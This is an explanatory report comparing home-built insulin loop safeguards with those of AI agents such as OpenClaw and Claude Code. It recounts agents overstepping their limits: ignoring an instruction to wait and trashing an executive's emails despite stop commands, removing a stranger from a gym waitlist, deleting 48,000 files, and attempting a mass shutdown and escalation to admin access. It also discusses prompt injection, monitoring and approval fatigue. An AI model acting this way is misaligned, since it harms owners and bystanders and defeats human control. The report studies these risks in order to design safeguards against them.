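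An error in the app's data file may have done as much harm as the models. The file's daily insulin total included about 20 units of boluses but omitted about 16 units of basal insulin. Gemini 3.6 Flash used the low figure in 49 of 50 runs and cut the safety limits partly because of it. Opus added the missing basal insulin to the total in all 11 of the runs that passed the check. This complicates Street's criticism of textbook knowledge. In April, general knowledge about diabetes led the models away from the user's data, but here it helped some of them detect the error.

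Street concluded that tidy data stops models misreading figures, but that they still draw wrong conclusions. The first part of that claim is less certain than it sounds. In August, at least 96.8% of the figures each model quoted appeared somewhere in the file, which seems a huge improvement on April. But most of the misquoted figures in April were also real values from the data, attached to the wrong time, so the August measure might have counted many of them as correct. In 30 of the August runs, the model placed the night-time lows at the wrong hour.

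The study used one person's record, so it can't measure how often TuneMyBG users received harmful advice. But it shows that two people with identical data could have received opposite advice, each with the app's approval. After Street published his results, the developer withdrew the app and refunded subscribers.

### Why a wrong setting can do more harm than a wrong meal

A wrong carbohydrate estimate affects one meal, and the maximum bolus limits the first dose. Suppose the paella contained 55 grams and the user needed 5.5 units, but they entered 484 grams. If their maximum bolus is 8 units, they get 2.5 units too many instead of 42.9. At a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, the loop could make up for that by stopping basal insulin for two and a half hours. The user is also awake and looking at the food, so they may notice that the number is far too high.

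The protection depends on the limit the user has set. AAPS allows an adult up to 17 units in one bolus, which in this case would be 11.5 units too many. At 40 mg/dL per unit, the excess is enough to lower glucose by 460 mg/dL, far more than the loop could correct by stopping basal insulin.

The false meal also stays in the program's records. The program therefore predicts a large rise in glucose and may add still more insulin, so the limits on carbohydrate entries and on insulin on board matter as well.

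A wrong sensitivity factor affects every automatic correction until somebody changes it back, and it also distorts the forecast. Suppose Street's true factor is 56, his glucose is 200 mg/dL, his target is 100 and he has 2 units of insulin on board.

| | Factor of 56 | Factor of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fall from insulin on board | 112 mg/dL | 60 mg/dL |
| Forecast | 88 mg/dL | 140 mg/dL |
| Program's response | Reduce insulin | Add about 1.3 units |

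Those 1.3 units would actually lower his glucose by about 75 mg/dL, from 88 to 13. The loop would probably cut insulin before then because his glucose would be falling faster than predicted, and the usual caps would still apply. But it would repeat the same error every few minutes, including while he slept. He might need days of readings to see the pattern, and could blame a different setting.

The caps protect the user only if the model can't change them, because a model that can raise them could make a dosing error and also remove the protection against it. TuneMyBG asked chatbots to review the maximum insulin on board and maximum basal rate along with the other settings.

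### Three ways to attach a model

A model can make the same mistakes whether the user copies data into a chatbot, the app connects to the model with the user's own paid access key, or the project hosts a service for everyone. But the developer's ability to catch those mistakes differs across the three setups, as Diabettech points out.

| What the developer can do | Copying to a chatbot | User's own key | Hosted service |
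|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model from changing dose limits | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat a question and show the range of answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Check quoted readings against the user's data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keep everyone on a tested model version | No | No, if the user picks the model | Yes |
| See what advice users received | No | No | Yes |
| Withdraw a bad model version for everyone | No | No | Yes |

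The one advantage of copying is that users have to retype every number, which gives them a chance to question it. An app can still check copied advice. TuneMyBG's users pasted the answer back into the app, which could have compared the advice with their data but checked its format instead.

Developers have already proposed the second arrangement for Loop. *LoopInsights AI-powered therapy settings analysis* (taylorpatterson-T1D, February 2026) offers code that sends summaries of a user's data to a model of their choice and returns suggested settings. The code limits each suggestion to a 20% change from the current value, keeps a history, lets users undo changes and normally asks them to confirm each one. But it also includes a hidden developer mode that applies changes automatically. With that mode on, no person would approve the new settings or the resulting doses.

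The 20% limit is useful, but it applies to one change at a time. If a user accepted three successive 20% cuts, a sensitivity factor of 56 would fall to about 29, close to the lowest value DeepSeek proposed. Measuring the limit from the last settings a clinician had checked would prevent this drift, but it would also block a large change the user needed.

The same developer proposed a photo tool, but GitHub now lists the proposal as closed. taylorpatterson-T1D (2026), in *FoodFinder AI-powered & barcode food identification for carb entry*, explains that the tool fills in the carbohydrate field but never gives a bolus. The user can edit the number before confirming it. Street would go further and leave the field empty, so that the user has to type the number. FoodFinder also displays a confidence score and, more recently, a range such as 42 to 58 grams. The score is little help if it works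 no better than the scores in Street's test. A range from repeated queries would be informative, but one that the model supplies in a single answer could have the same weakness.

According to notes on the LoopInsights code, the developer set the model's randomness to zero to make its analysis "deterministic", so the same data would always produce the same answer. Street's photo test suggests this may not work, because he got different answers with nearly the same setting.

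Another project, GlycemicGPT, connects a glucose sensor and insulin pump to an AI analysis engine on the user's own equipment. The project describes the analysis as "always on, always watching", but the software only makes suggestions. The developer uses it every day and warns that it is early software without broad testing. In the *Show HN* discussion at launch, an AndroidAPS user asked how it dealt with hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, and what it added to existing tools such as Autotune, which adjusts settings by ordinary calculation. The second question applies to all these projects, because a fixed calculation that did the same job would be open to inspection and would give the same answer every time.

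### The monitoring bind

When an app relies on each user's own API key instead of a hosted service, its developer can't find out whether the advice is still good once people are using it. The model provider could release an update that gives worse advice, and the developer might never know. FoodFinder, for example, sends no usage data to its developer, which protects users' privacy but also prevents the developer from seeing a run of bad estimates.

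One bad version of a hosted service could reach every user on the same day, while a person who pastes data into a chatbot risks only their own health. The hosted service is therefore safer only if its operator builds the monitoring first and acts on it.

Street calls the result a bind because, as he reads device law, the only arrangement that allows monitoring also makes its operator a manufacturer. He writes that he hasn't found a way out.

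A tool's design doesn't by itself determine whether it is legally a medical device. TuneMyBG relied on copying and pasting, but Street considered it a medical device because the developer sold a finished app whose prompts and checks turned a chat into a settings review.

Testing before release would reduce the problem but not remove it. The TuneMyBG study cost about £150, so most projects could afford something similar, but it covered only one person and the models available that month. Users could also volunteer their records, as some already do through the OpenAPS Data Commons. If those records included the model's answers, developers would see some of the advice people receive. They would still miss people who don't share their data, and would probably find out about a bad update too late to protect the first users.

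Street proposes giving the model a task that needs less monitoring, which is explaining what the loop has already done, such as why it stopped insulin at three in the morning. The algorithm logs the reasons for its decisions, so the app can check the explanation against the log before displaying it, and the model never proposes a dose or a setting. He considers carb estimates defensible if the app shows a range and has the user confirm the food first, but he wouldn't release a tool that generates settings. A wrong explanation can still do harm if it persuades someone to change a correct setting. But developers can test explanations against known answers, which don't exist for most settings.

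## What happens when people leave general-purpose agents running

The language models in the insulin tests could only give advice. A general-purpose agent also acts on the model's output, using whatever accounts and files its owner has connected. Often nobody is watching, because people use these agents to get work done while they do something else.

### How OpenClaw reaches a user's accounts and computer

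OpenClaw is one of the best-known agents that people run themselves. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it as Warelay in November 2025, and it became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026 after several name changes.

Its central program, the gateway, runs on a computer the owner controls. The owner sends it a task through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The gateway passes the message, the earlier conversation and a list of tools to a language model. If the model's reply contains a tool call, for example to run a command, open a web page or change a file, the gateway runs the tool and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

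The damage a mistake can do depends on what the owner has connected. An agent that can run commands on a computer can do almost anything its owner could do by typing on it. The owner can also link other devices, so a gateway on one machine can run commands on another. OpenClaw keeps login details for connected services and a record of past conversations on the gateway's disk, where any program with access to those files can read them.

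By default, OpenClaw runs commands on its owner's computer without asking for approval. Its developers call this "intentional UX", a deliberate design choice, in the security guide, which assumes that each installation has a single trusted owner. The documentation still described this default after version 2.0 came out in August 2026.

Owners can choose stricter controls. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a "safety interlock" that lets a command run only if the general policy and a list of permitted commands both allow it and, where the owner requires approval, the owner approves it. If the software can't identify exactly which file an approved command would run, it blocks the command.

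OpenClaw's developers advise people to start with the least access that works and widen it as they gain confidence. AndroidAPS enforces a similar progression by locking functions until the user completes its objectives, whereas OpenClaw leaves it to the owner. OpenClaw includes an audit command that looks for risky settings. The command can repair some automatically, such as group chats that are open to anyone, but it only warns about commands that run without approval. The developers also tell users that no setup is "perfectly secure".

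### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, she described on X how an OpenClaw agent had deleted emails she had told it to leave alone.

A Meta executive's OpenClaw agent had managed a test inbox well for weeks and had gained her trust on small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then connected her larger main inbox. She asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports.

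A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw compacts it by replacing older parts with a shorter summary. Yue said this step lost the instruction to wait, according to the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page. If so, the text sent to the model still described the task of clearing the inbox but left out the instruction to wait.

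Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced Yue's screenshot of what followed. The agent searched the inbox 20 emails at a time. It then posted a "Nuclear option" to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't already on a list of emails to keep. At 6 p.m. Yue asked what was going on, then tried repeatedly to stop it, but the commands continued. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and shut it down there.

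Accounts differ on how many emails she lost. TechBriefly reported more than 200, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported "hundreds". Gizmodo reported that her entire inbox was gone, while the AI Incident Database's title describes only an attempt to delete her emails. A few hundred is the most plausible figure, because the agent's plan spared recent emails and she stopped it partway. Many mail services keep trashed messages for a while, so she may have been able to recover some.

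Yue's explanation is that compaction removed the instruction. It fits the way the software works, but a model can also fail to follow an instruction that is still in its text, and the screenshot can't rule that out.

Either way, only an instruction in the conversation was restraining the agent. OpenClaw's approval setting is part of its configuration, which compaction doesn't change. If Yue had required approval for the commands that changed her email, the software would have held each one until she agreed, even if the model no longer had her instruction. Her attempts to stop the agent probably failed for a related reason. An ordinary chat message adds text for the model to process, perhaps only after the commands already under way have finished, but doesn't switch the program off.

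Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*. That seems harsh, since she had started small and widened the agent's access only after weeks of good results, much as the project recommends. But if the test inbox never held enough email to trigger compaction, those weeks could not have shown her what would happen when compaction occurred.

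### Exposed installations, harmful add-ons and later losses

An agent can also do harm when someone other than its owner gains influence over it. If an installation is reachable from the public internet without a strong password, a stranger may be able to use it with the owner's permissions. OpenClaw's developers tell owners to fix this immediately. They also warn that anyone who can message a shared agent can direct it to use the same tools, so a company chat channel can give every member access to one person's files.

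Add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills, carry a similar risk. A skill runs with all the agent's permissions, so a malicious one could copy private data or passwords. The Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model* rates this threat as critical. OpenClaw scans skills' code for dangerous patterns. This should catch crude attacks but can miss a harmful skill that doesn't match a known pattern.

Another danger is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in an email or on a web page as an instruction. OpenClaw's maintainers usually close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past one of the software's access controls. This is a reasonable way to sort bugs, because the weakness is in the language model and a patch to OpenClaw can't remove it. But an attack that doesn't get past those controls can still delete a user's files.

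The agent in the inbox case harmed its owner, but by August 2026 another agent had reportedly harmed a stranger. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes an agent that removed another person from a waiting list. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the owner had asked it to book a class, and it was trying to move the owner up the list. The person it removed had not agreed to any risk and could not change the agent's settings.

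The following month Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026), which summarises a report by TechRadar. Yue had time to reach her computer, but at this speed an owner who stopped the agent within 10 seconds would still have lost almost 5,000 files.

### How closely people supervise their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the most detailed figures on everyday supervision of agents. It analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings.

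Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people who had used it around 10 times.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions are a weak measure of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

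A person also has to be present to interrupt an agent. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. These figures therefore describe people working alongside an agent, mostly on software they can test before anyone uses it. We can learn much less from them about an agent that sorts email overnight.

Claude Code sometimes stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, and it stopped more often to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

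The researchers also examined 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that other companies' agents requested from Anthropic's models.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as limited permissions | 80% |
| A person involved in some way | 73% |
| An action that appeared irreversible | 0.8% |

The first two figures are probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude, which did the classifying, sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The share with a person involved fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where checking every step takes longest.

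The third figure is small, but agents take many actions. If an agent took 100 actions a day and 0.8% were irreversible, it would do something irreversible on most days. Usually its owner would have wanted this, since even sending an email to a customer counts as irreversible. The figure measures how often a mistake could be permanent, not how often mistakes happen. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises that nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, so the figure isn't typical of every use.

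### Whether approval prompts catch dangerous actions

Asking a person to approve each action may be a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people approve almost everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. People also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Plans may be easier to judge because they describe everything the agent is about to do, whereas a prompt often shows one technical command among dozens.

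An experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate program, a classifier, checks each action and blocks those it flags as too risky.

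| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Testers did worse as they tired of the prompts, blocking about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A person would have added little as a second check, since testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

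These testers probably read prompts less carefully than people usually do, because they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode lets customers run its agent for longer. But to match auto mode, people working on their own projects would have to be more than six times as good at spotting danger as the testers, and the drop after 50 prompts suggests that few could keep that up all day.

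The experiment doesn't show that all human approval is useless. Yue wanted to make one decision about a list of emails, which is closer to reviewing a plan than to approving hundreds of separate commands.

### Why lists of incidents can't give a rate

Lists of agent incidents, like reports of harm from home-built insulin systems, leave out many events that never become public, and nobody knows how much people use either kind of software.

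The AI Incident Database's entry for the deleted inbox, number 1542, rests on a single report. The event became public because Yue posted about it, and it attracted attention because of her job. Someone less prominent who lost as many emails might have told nobody. In the gym case, the person who lost a place on the waiting list might never have learned that an agent was responsible.

Near misses are even less likely to become public. Anthropic describes three from inside the company, which outsiders know about only because it chose to publish them. Auto mode blocked all three. In one, Claude attempted a mass shutdown that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In another, it tried to publish a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed. In the third, it responded to a request for read-only access to billing records by trying to use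 a role with full administrative control.

How much people use these agents is just as hard to establish. Anyone can install OpenClaw without registering, and an installation may handle one message a week or work all night. Even Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests from a customer belong to the same agent session.

From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions manually, and in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode.

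Those percentages apply only to flagged sessions. The rate across all sessions also depends on how many the safety system flagged:

harm per session = share of sessions flagged × share of flagged sessions with harm

The rate of serious harm among manual sessions would be about 6 in 10,000 if the system flagged 1% of them, and about 6 in 100,000 if it flagged 0.1%. The comparison between the two modes also depends on how often the system flagged each. If it flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher overall rate of serious harm, despite its lower percentage among flagged sessions. People also chose which mode to use, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

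### How the project, Anthropic and governments responded

OpenClaw's current safeguards include the audit, the approval settings, the scan of add-ons and a restrictive configuration that owners can copy. That configuration keeps the gateway off the network and blocks commands and file tools. The owner can then turn on individual tools for agents they trust. This setup would limit the damage from many mistakes, but an owner has to know about it and accept a much less capable agent. Someone who installs OpenClaw to clear an inbox may do neither.

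From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another setting. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would follow a week later. In auto mode, a classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

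Auto mode also ignores permission rules that many users had written so broadly that almost any command could run unchecked. It never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server, so a user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

This approach replaces a tired person with a software classifier that can also be wrong. In the testers' experiment, it missed about one dangerous command in nine. It would still protect most people better than prompts they barely read, but an owner who trusts it completely may stop looking for the commands it misses.

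Governments have mostly relied on existing law. The European Commission tells companies that the EU's rules for AI systems and models already cover agents, which aren't a separate legal category. It calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including testing agents. Anthropic argues that it is too early for rules on how people must supervise agents, and that requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit from the absence of such rules, but the testers' results support its argument.

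### Personal use under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties according to how risky a system's purpose is. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed most of the strictest rules, those for "high-risk" systems. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit assessment, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, including medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI kept their original date of 2 August 2026.

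Someone who runs an agent at home for private purposes has almost no duties under the Act. The Act calls a user with legal duties a "deployer" and excludes from that definition anyone using AI in a personal, non-professional activity. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the July changes left this exemption in place.

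The exemption depends on the user's purpose, not on who could get hurt. Lawmakers acknowledged in the European Commission's text of *Recital 13* that a system may affect people other than its user. Even so, the owner of the gym-booking agent would probably be exempt, because booking a class is a private matter. Other laws, such as those on unauthorised access to computers, could still apply.

The legal position is less clear for people who build an agent from scratch. The Act places its main duties on "providers", who develop a system and either put it on the market or put it into service under their own name. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". The personal exemption covers only the duties of deployers, so on a literal reading someone who built a high-risk system at home and used it alone could be its provider. A regulator would probably have little interest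 in such a person. Most home agents are unaffected, because the Act sets no duties for minimal-risk systems.

### Publishing or modifying an agent

The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, as OpenClaw is. The exemption does not apply if someone markets the system or puts it into service as high-risk, or if the system falls under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. The Commission states that the transparency rules apply to agents meant to interact with people or generate content, so those rules may still cover an open-source agent.

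A general-purpose agent could also lose the exemption because of how its developers describe it. Under draft Commission guidelines, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). A disclaimer isn't enough if the provider's own examples promote such a use. The draft also covers agents that carry out linked actions for a high-risk purpose (Arthur Cox, *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*).

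On a strict reading of the draft, the developers of a general-purpose agent would have to comply with the high-risk rules because a few people might use it to screen job applicants. In the July amendment, lawmakers took a narrower approach to one category of high-risk AI, the "safety components" of products. They stated that this category doesn't include AI meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience.

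Someone who modifies another developer's system can become its provider in three main ways: by putting their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons warned that a system's initial classification can therefore affect people who later modify or rebrand it.

Changing an open-source agent's purpose is the most likely way for someone who modifies it to become a provider under the EU AI Act. The Act defines a substantial modification partly by whether the provider planned for the change in the system's original conformity assessment, which high-risk systems must pass before release. An ordinary agent never had that assessment, so adding a calendar tool to OpenClaw would be unlikely to count. Adapting OpenClaw to rank job applicants and supplying it to employers probably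 would make the person a provider. The Commission was still writing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

| What the person does | Probable position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Runs an agent on private email | Exempt from a deployer's duties |
| Runs the same agent for a business | A deployer, with few duties unless the use is high-risk |
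| Publishes a free, open-source fork | Exempt, unless the system is high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules |
| Adapts an agent for a high-risk use and supplies it to others | Can become a provider, with the full high-risk duties once they apply |

Most people who customise an agent change the software around a language model, not the model itself. The EU AI Act treats models and AI systems separately, and a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Separate rules for companies that supply general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but connecting a rented model to an inbox doesn't make the agent's owner a supplier of that model.

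The Act is also unlikely to fill the gaps in the incident lists, because deleting a few hundred emails would probably not count as a "serious incident". The Act defines that as an incident that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

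## Which lessons carry over and which do not

The case for learning from home-built insulin systems rests on an analogy. People combined parts that nobody had approved for use together, took certain precautions and let the systems run unsupervised, and most of the measured outcomes were good. People who run AI agents also combine parts and leave them running, but we can expect the same precautions to protect them only if agents share the features that made each precaution work.

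### How the two cases compare

| Feature | Home-built insulin system | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Raise, lower or stop one drug | Anything the connected accounts and tools allow |
| Predictability | The classic algorithms give the same dose for the same inputs | The same request can lead to different actions, and the supplier can change the model |
| Feedback | A glucose reading every few minutes, though insulin acts slowly | Often none until somebody notices a missing file or a wrong message |
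| Reversibility | Insulin stays in the body, but sugar can counter it | The owner can often restore a trashed email but can't take back a sent one |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly the user, or a child whose parent built the system | The owner and anyone the agent deals with |
| Hostile input | Possible but unusual | Possible in every email or web page the agent reads |
| Users' skill and motive | Daily experience of diabetes, often weeks of study | Anything from expert programming to wanting a chore done |
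| Risk of doing nothing | High, because dosing by hand also causes severe lows | Usually low |

Agents are an easier case than insulin systems because few of an agent's actions can kill anyone, and switching one off usually only inconveniences its owner.

In most other ways, AI agents are the harder case. An insulin program can soon check its forecast against measured glucose, so it can correct a small error before it grows. An agent that sorts email can confirm that a message has moved, but not that the owner wanted it moved.

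Hostile input also changes what a safeguard has to do. The insulin developers mostly planned for accidents, such as a lost connection or a failing sensor. An attacker can keep rewording a malicious email until one version works, and so may find a gap that an accident would rarely hit.

How much risk is worth accepting depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Someone who gives up a home-built loop still has to take insulin, which is itself dangerous, so the loop only has to be safer than that. The alternative to an email agent is usually reading the email oneself, which carries little risk, so the agent needs a lower risk of serious harm to be worth using, unless its owner depends on it for something important.

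### Limits the model cannot change

The pump ignores any command above its own maximum rate, so the limit holds even if the program sending the command is faulty. This works because nearly all the harm an insulin program can do depends on a single quantity, the amount of insulin, and all the insulin passes through a single device. The OpenAPS developers also kept the maximum low enough that the user could counter the worst malfunction by eating sugar.

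They came to believe that these constraints made oref0 "extremely robust" to wrong settings and bad sensor data. That claim is too strong, because about a third of the simulated faults led to a hazard, but a cap can be useful without preventing every hazard.

Agents meet the condition for countable harms, such as money spent, files deleted or messages sent. A bank can refuse a payment above a set amount without knowing why the agent requested it. A limit like this doesn't work for the content of a message, because one short email can give away a password.

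As with insulin caps, the limit also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. An agent that can run any command on its owner's computer may be able to edit the file that contains its restrictions. A limit that the bank or mail service enforces is therefore much stronger than one in the agent's settings.

### Permissions that expire and a safe state on failure

Each temporary insulin rate ends by itself, and the pump returns to the user's schedule. Expiring permissions work only if there is a reasonable default to return to and the permitted action's effects don't last much longer than the permission. Insulin only partly meets the second condition, since a dose keeps acting for hours.

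An agent's access to an account can expire in the same way, with the owner doing the work by default. But many of the agent's actions have lasting effects. If an agent publishes a private document, ending its access an hour later doesn't make the document private again. Expiry is most useful when an owner has forgotten about the access, such as when an agent can still read a work inbox months after finishing the job.

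Stopping is often safer for an agent than for an insulin system. Email can wait until morning, but a person whose pump stops will eventually develop ketoacidosis. The exceptions are jobs that other people rely on and tasks that are unsafe to leave half finished. An agent that has cancelled one flight but not yet booked another should probably not stop there.

The harder problem is detecting when an agent should stop, because it can fail safely only if something detects the failure. A program can easily detect a missing glucose reading, but an agent that has lost an instruction, as the inbox agent probably did, may have nothing to alert it, because the remaining text still looks like a complete request.

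### Powers earned in stages

AndroidAPS makes users try the program with limited powers first, and OpenAPS advises new users to stay on the original algorithm until they are satisfied that it is safe. Staged use can reveal a wrong setting because the program and the user's settings stay much the same from one stage to the next, so a basal rate that is too high at first will still be too high later.

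Agents meet this condition poorly. A supplier can replace a model overnight with a new version that has no track record. A larger job can also cause a failure that a smaller one would not, as may have happened with Yue's inbox.

A short clean record proves little in either case. By the rule of three, an agent that has worked for three weeks without a serious mistake could still average one a week. Owners would learn more from testing the agent on a large copy of the real data and repeating the test whenever the model changed. Starting with few permissions is still sensible because it limits the damage while the owner is learning, but it gives little evidence that the agent is ready for more.

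### Deliberate friction

Building an insulin app, studying for the AndroidAPS exam and retyping a chatbot's answers all slow the user down.

Friction helps only if people can judge the decision they are making. Someone who has lived with diabetes for years will probably notice a bolus four times the usual size, but an agent's owner may be asked to approve a technical command they don't understand. The approval-prompt experiment also suggests that frequent requests make people less careful.

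This lesson therefore carries over to a few large decisions, such as connecting a bank account or approving a plan to clear an inbox, but not to hundreds of small approvals. The insulin community puts most of its friction at the start. The program then adjusts basal insulin without requiring approval, which would be impractical every five minutes while the user sleeps.

### Readable logs and shared fault reports

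An insulin program's log records the calculation that produced the dose. A developer can run the same inputs through the same code and should get the same result, so one user's log can reveal a bug that affects everyone on that version.

The software around a model can keep a record of an agent's actions as good as an automated insulin system's, provided the agent can't alter it. The reasons a model gives are less reliable. In the tests on insulin settings, the glucose values that models cited to support their advice were often wrong. The same request may also produce a different action when it is run again, so a developer might never reproduce the fault.

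Shared fault reports work best when many people run the same system. Agent owners may use the same program to connect the model to their accounts, and a report about a bug in that program is useful to all of them. But they use different models, instructions and add-ons, so a report about the model's behaviour may not apply to anyone else.

Reports also need enough detail. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, classes the deleted inbox as harm to property but doesn't give the model, software version or settings. The insulin developers faced a similar lack of detail after the 2019 overdose. Sharing more reports would help agent developers only if people included those details.

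### Official standards for connecting parts

The FDA could write separate requirements for sensors, pumps and dosing algorithms because each has a narrow job. A tester can check whether a pump delivers the commanded dose and what it does when it loses contact.

A general-purpose model has no such defined task to test it against. Testing its connections to other services is more promising. For example, a standard could require every mail service to offer separate permissions for reading, drafting, sending and deleting, and to refuse any request outside the permissions granted. Testers could check this without predicting what the model would do.

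Even then, parts that are safe separately could be harmful in combination. An agent with permission to read email and open web pages could send out private text by putting it in a web address it opens, although neither permission explicitly covers sending data. And, as Tidepool found, companies don't necessarily connect their products just because a standard lets them.

### An email agent with three safeguards

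Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy an inbox of 10,000 emails overnight. They borrow three ideas from insulin systems:

- The mail service lets the agent move at most 50 emails to the trash each night.
- The agent's access expires after two hours.
- The owner can cut off its access from a phone, through the mail service and not through the agent.

The agent then loses its instructions and starts trashing all old emails, 20 at a time, as Yue's did. The service rejects the request partway through the third batch, so the owner wakes up to 50 emails in the trash and restores the ones they want. If they are awake, they can stop the agent sooner, without running to the computer.

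The cap would provide most of the protection. An agent working as fast as the programming agent that deleted 48,000 files, at almost 480 a second, would reach the cap in about a tenth of a second, long before anyone could press a button or the access could expire.

The same three safeguards do much less against other mistakes.

| What the agent does | Effect of the cap | Effect of expiry and the stop |
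|---|---|---|
| Trashes one email that the owner urgently needed | None, since one is within the limit | None unless the owner stops it first |
| Forwards a private email to a stranger | None, since nothing goes in the trash | Neither can bring the email back |
| Creates a rule that deletes all future mail from the bank | None if the service doesn't count deletions by rules | The rule keeps running after access ends |
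| Archives an invitation and reports that nothing needs a reply | None | None |

The mail rule most resembles a wrong insulin setting because it keeps repeating the mistake after the agent has stopped. The owner could block changes to rules and let the agent write drafts but not send them. That would make the agent safer but less useful to someone who wanted it to answer routine messages.

If the access also renews automatically every night, the agent can trash 1,500 emails in 30 days without exceeding the nightly cap. A cap on insulin on board has the same weakness over a long night. A monthly cap would help, as would requiring the owner to check the trash before renewing access.

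Nobody can list every row the table would need, though it is easy to think of a safeguard for each row it has. The insulin developers had a much shorter list to write because their program could only change the delivery of one drug.

### openpilot, a project with similar safeguards

openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software from comma.ai, a company that George Hotz founded in 2015. It runs on a $999 device that the owner fixes to the windscreen and connects to the car's own electronics. The software analyses camera images and steers, accelerates and brakes through the car's existing controls. On some models it only steers, and the factory cruise control still handles distance and braking, according to 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article from a Chinese car-industry outlet.

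comma.ai put its main safety limits outside the neural network, the part of the software that nobody can read as rules. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on the company's blog, describes a separate controller called panda between the device and the car. Panda passes on openpilot's commands only while cruise control is active, and pressing the brake must always cut them off. It also limits how quickly the car can change course. Under the steering limits in the company's *Safety* documentation, moving the car one metre sideways takes 0.9 seconds of maximum steering, which should give an attentive driver time to react.

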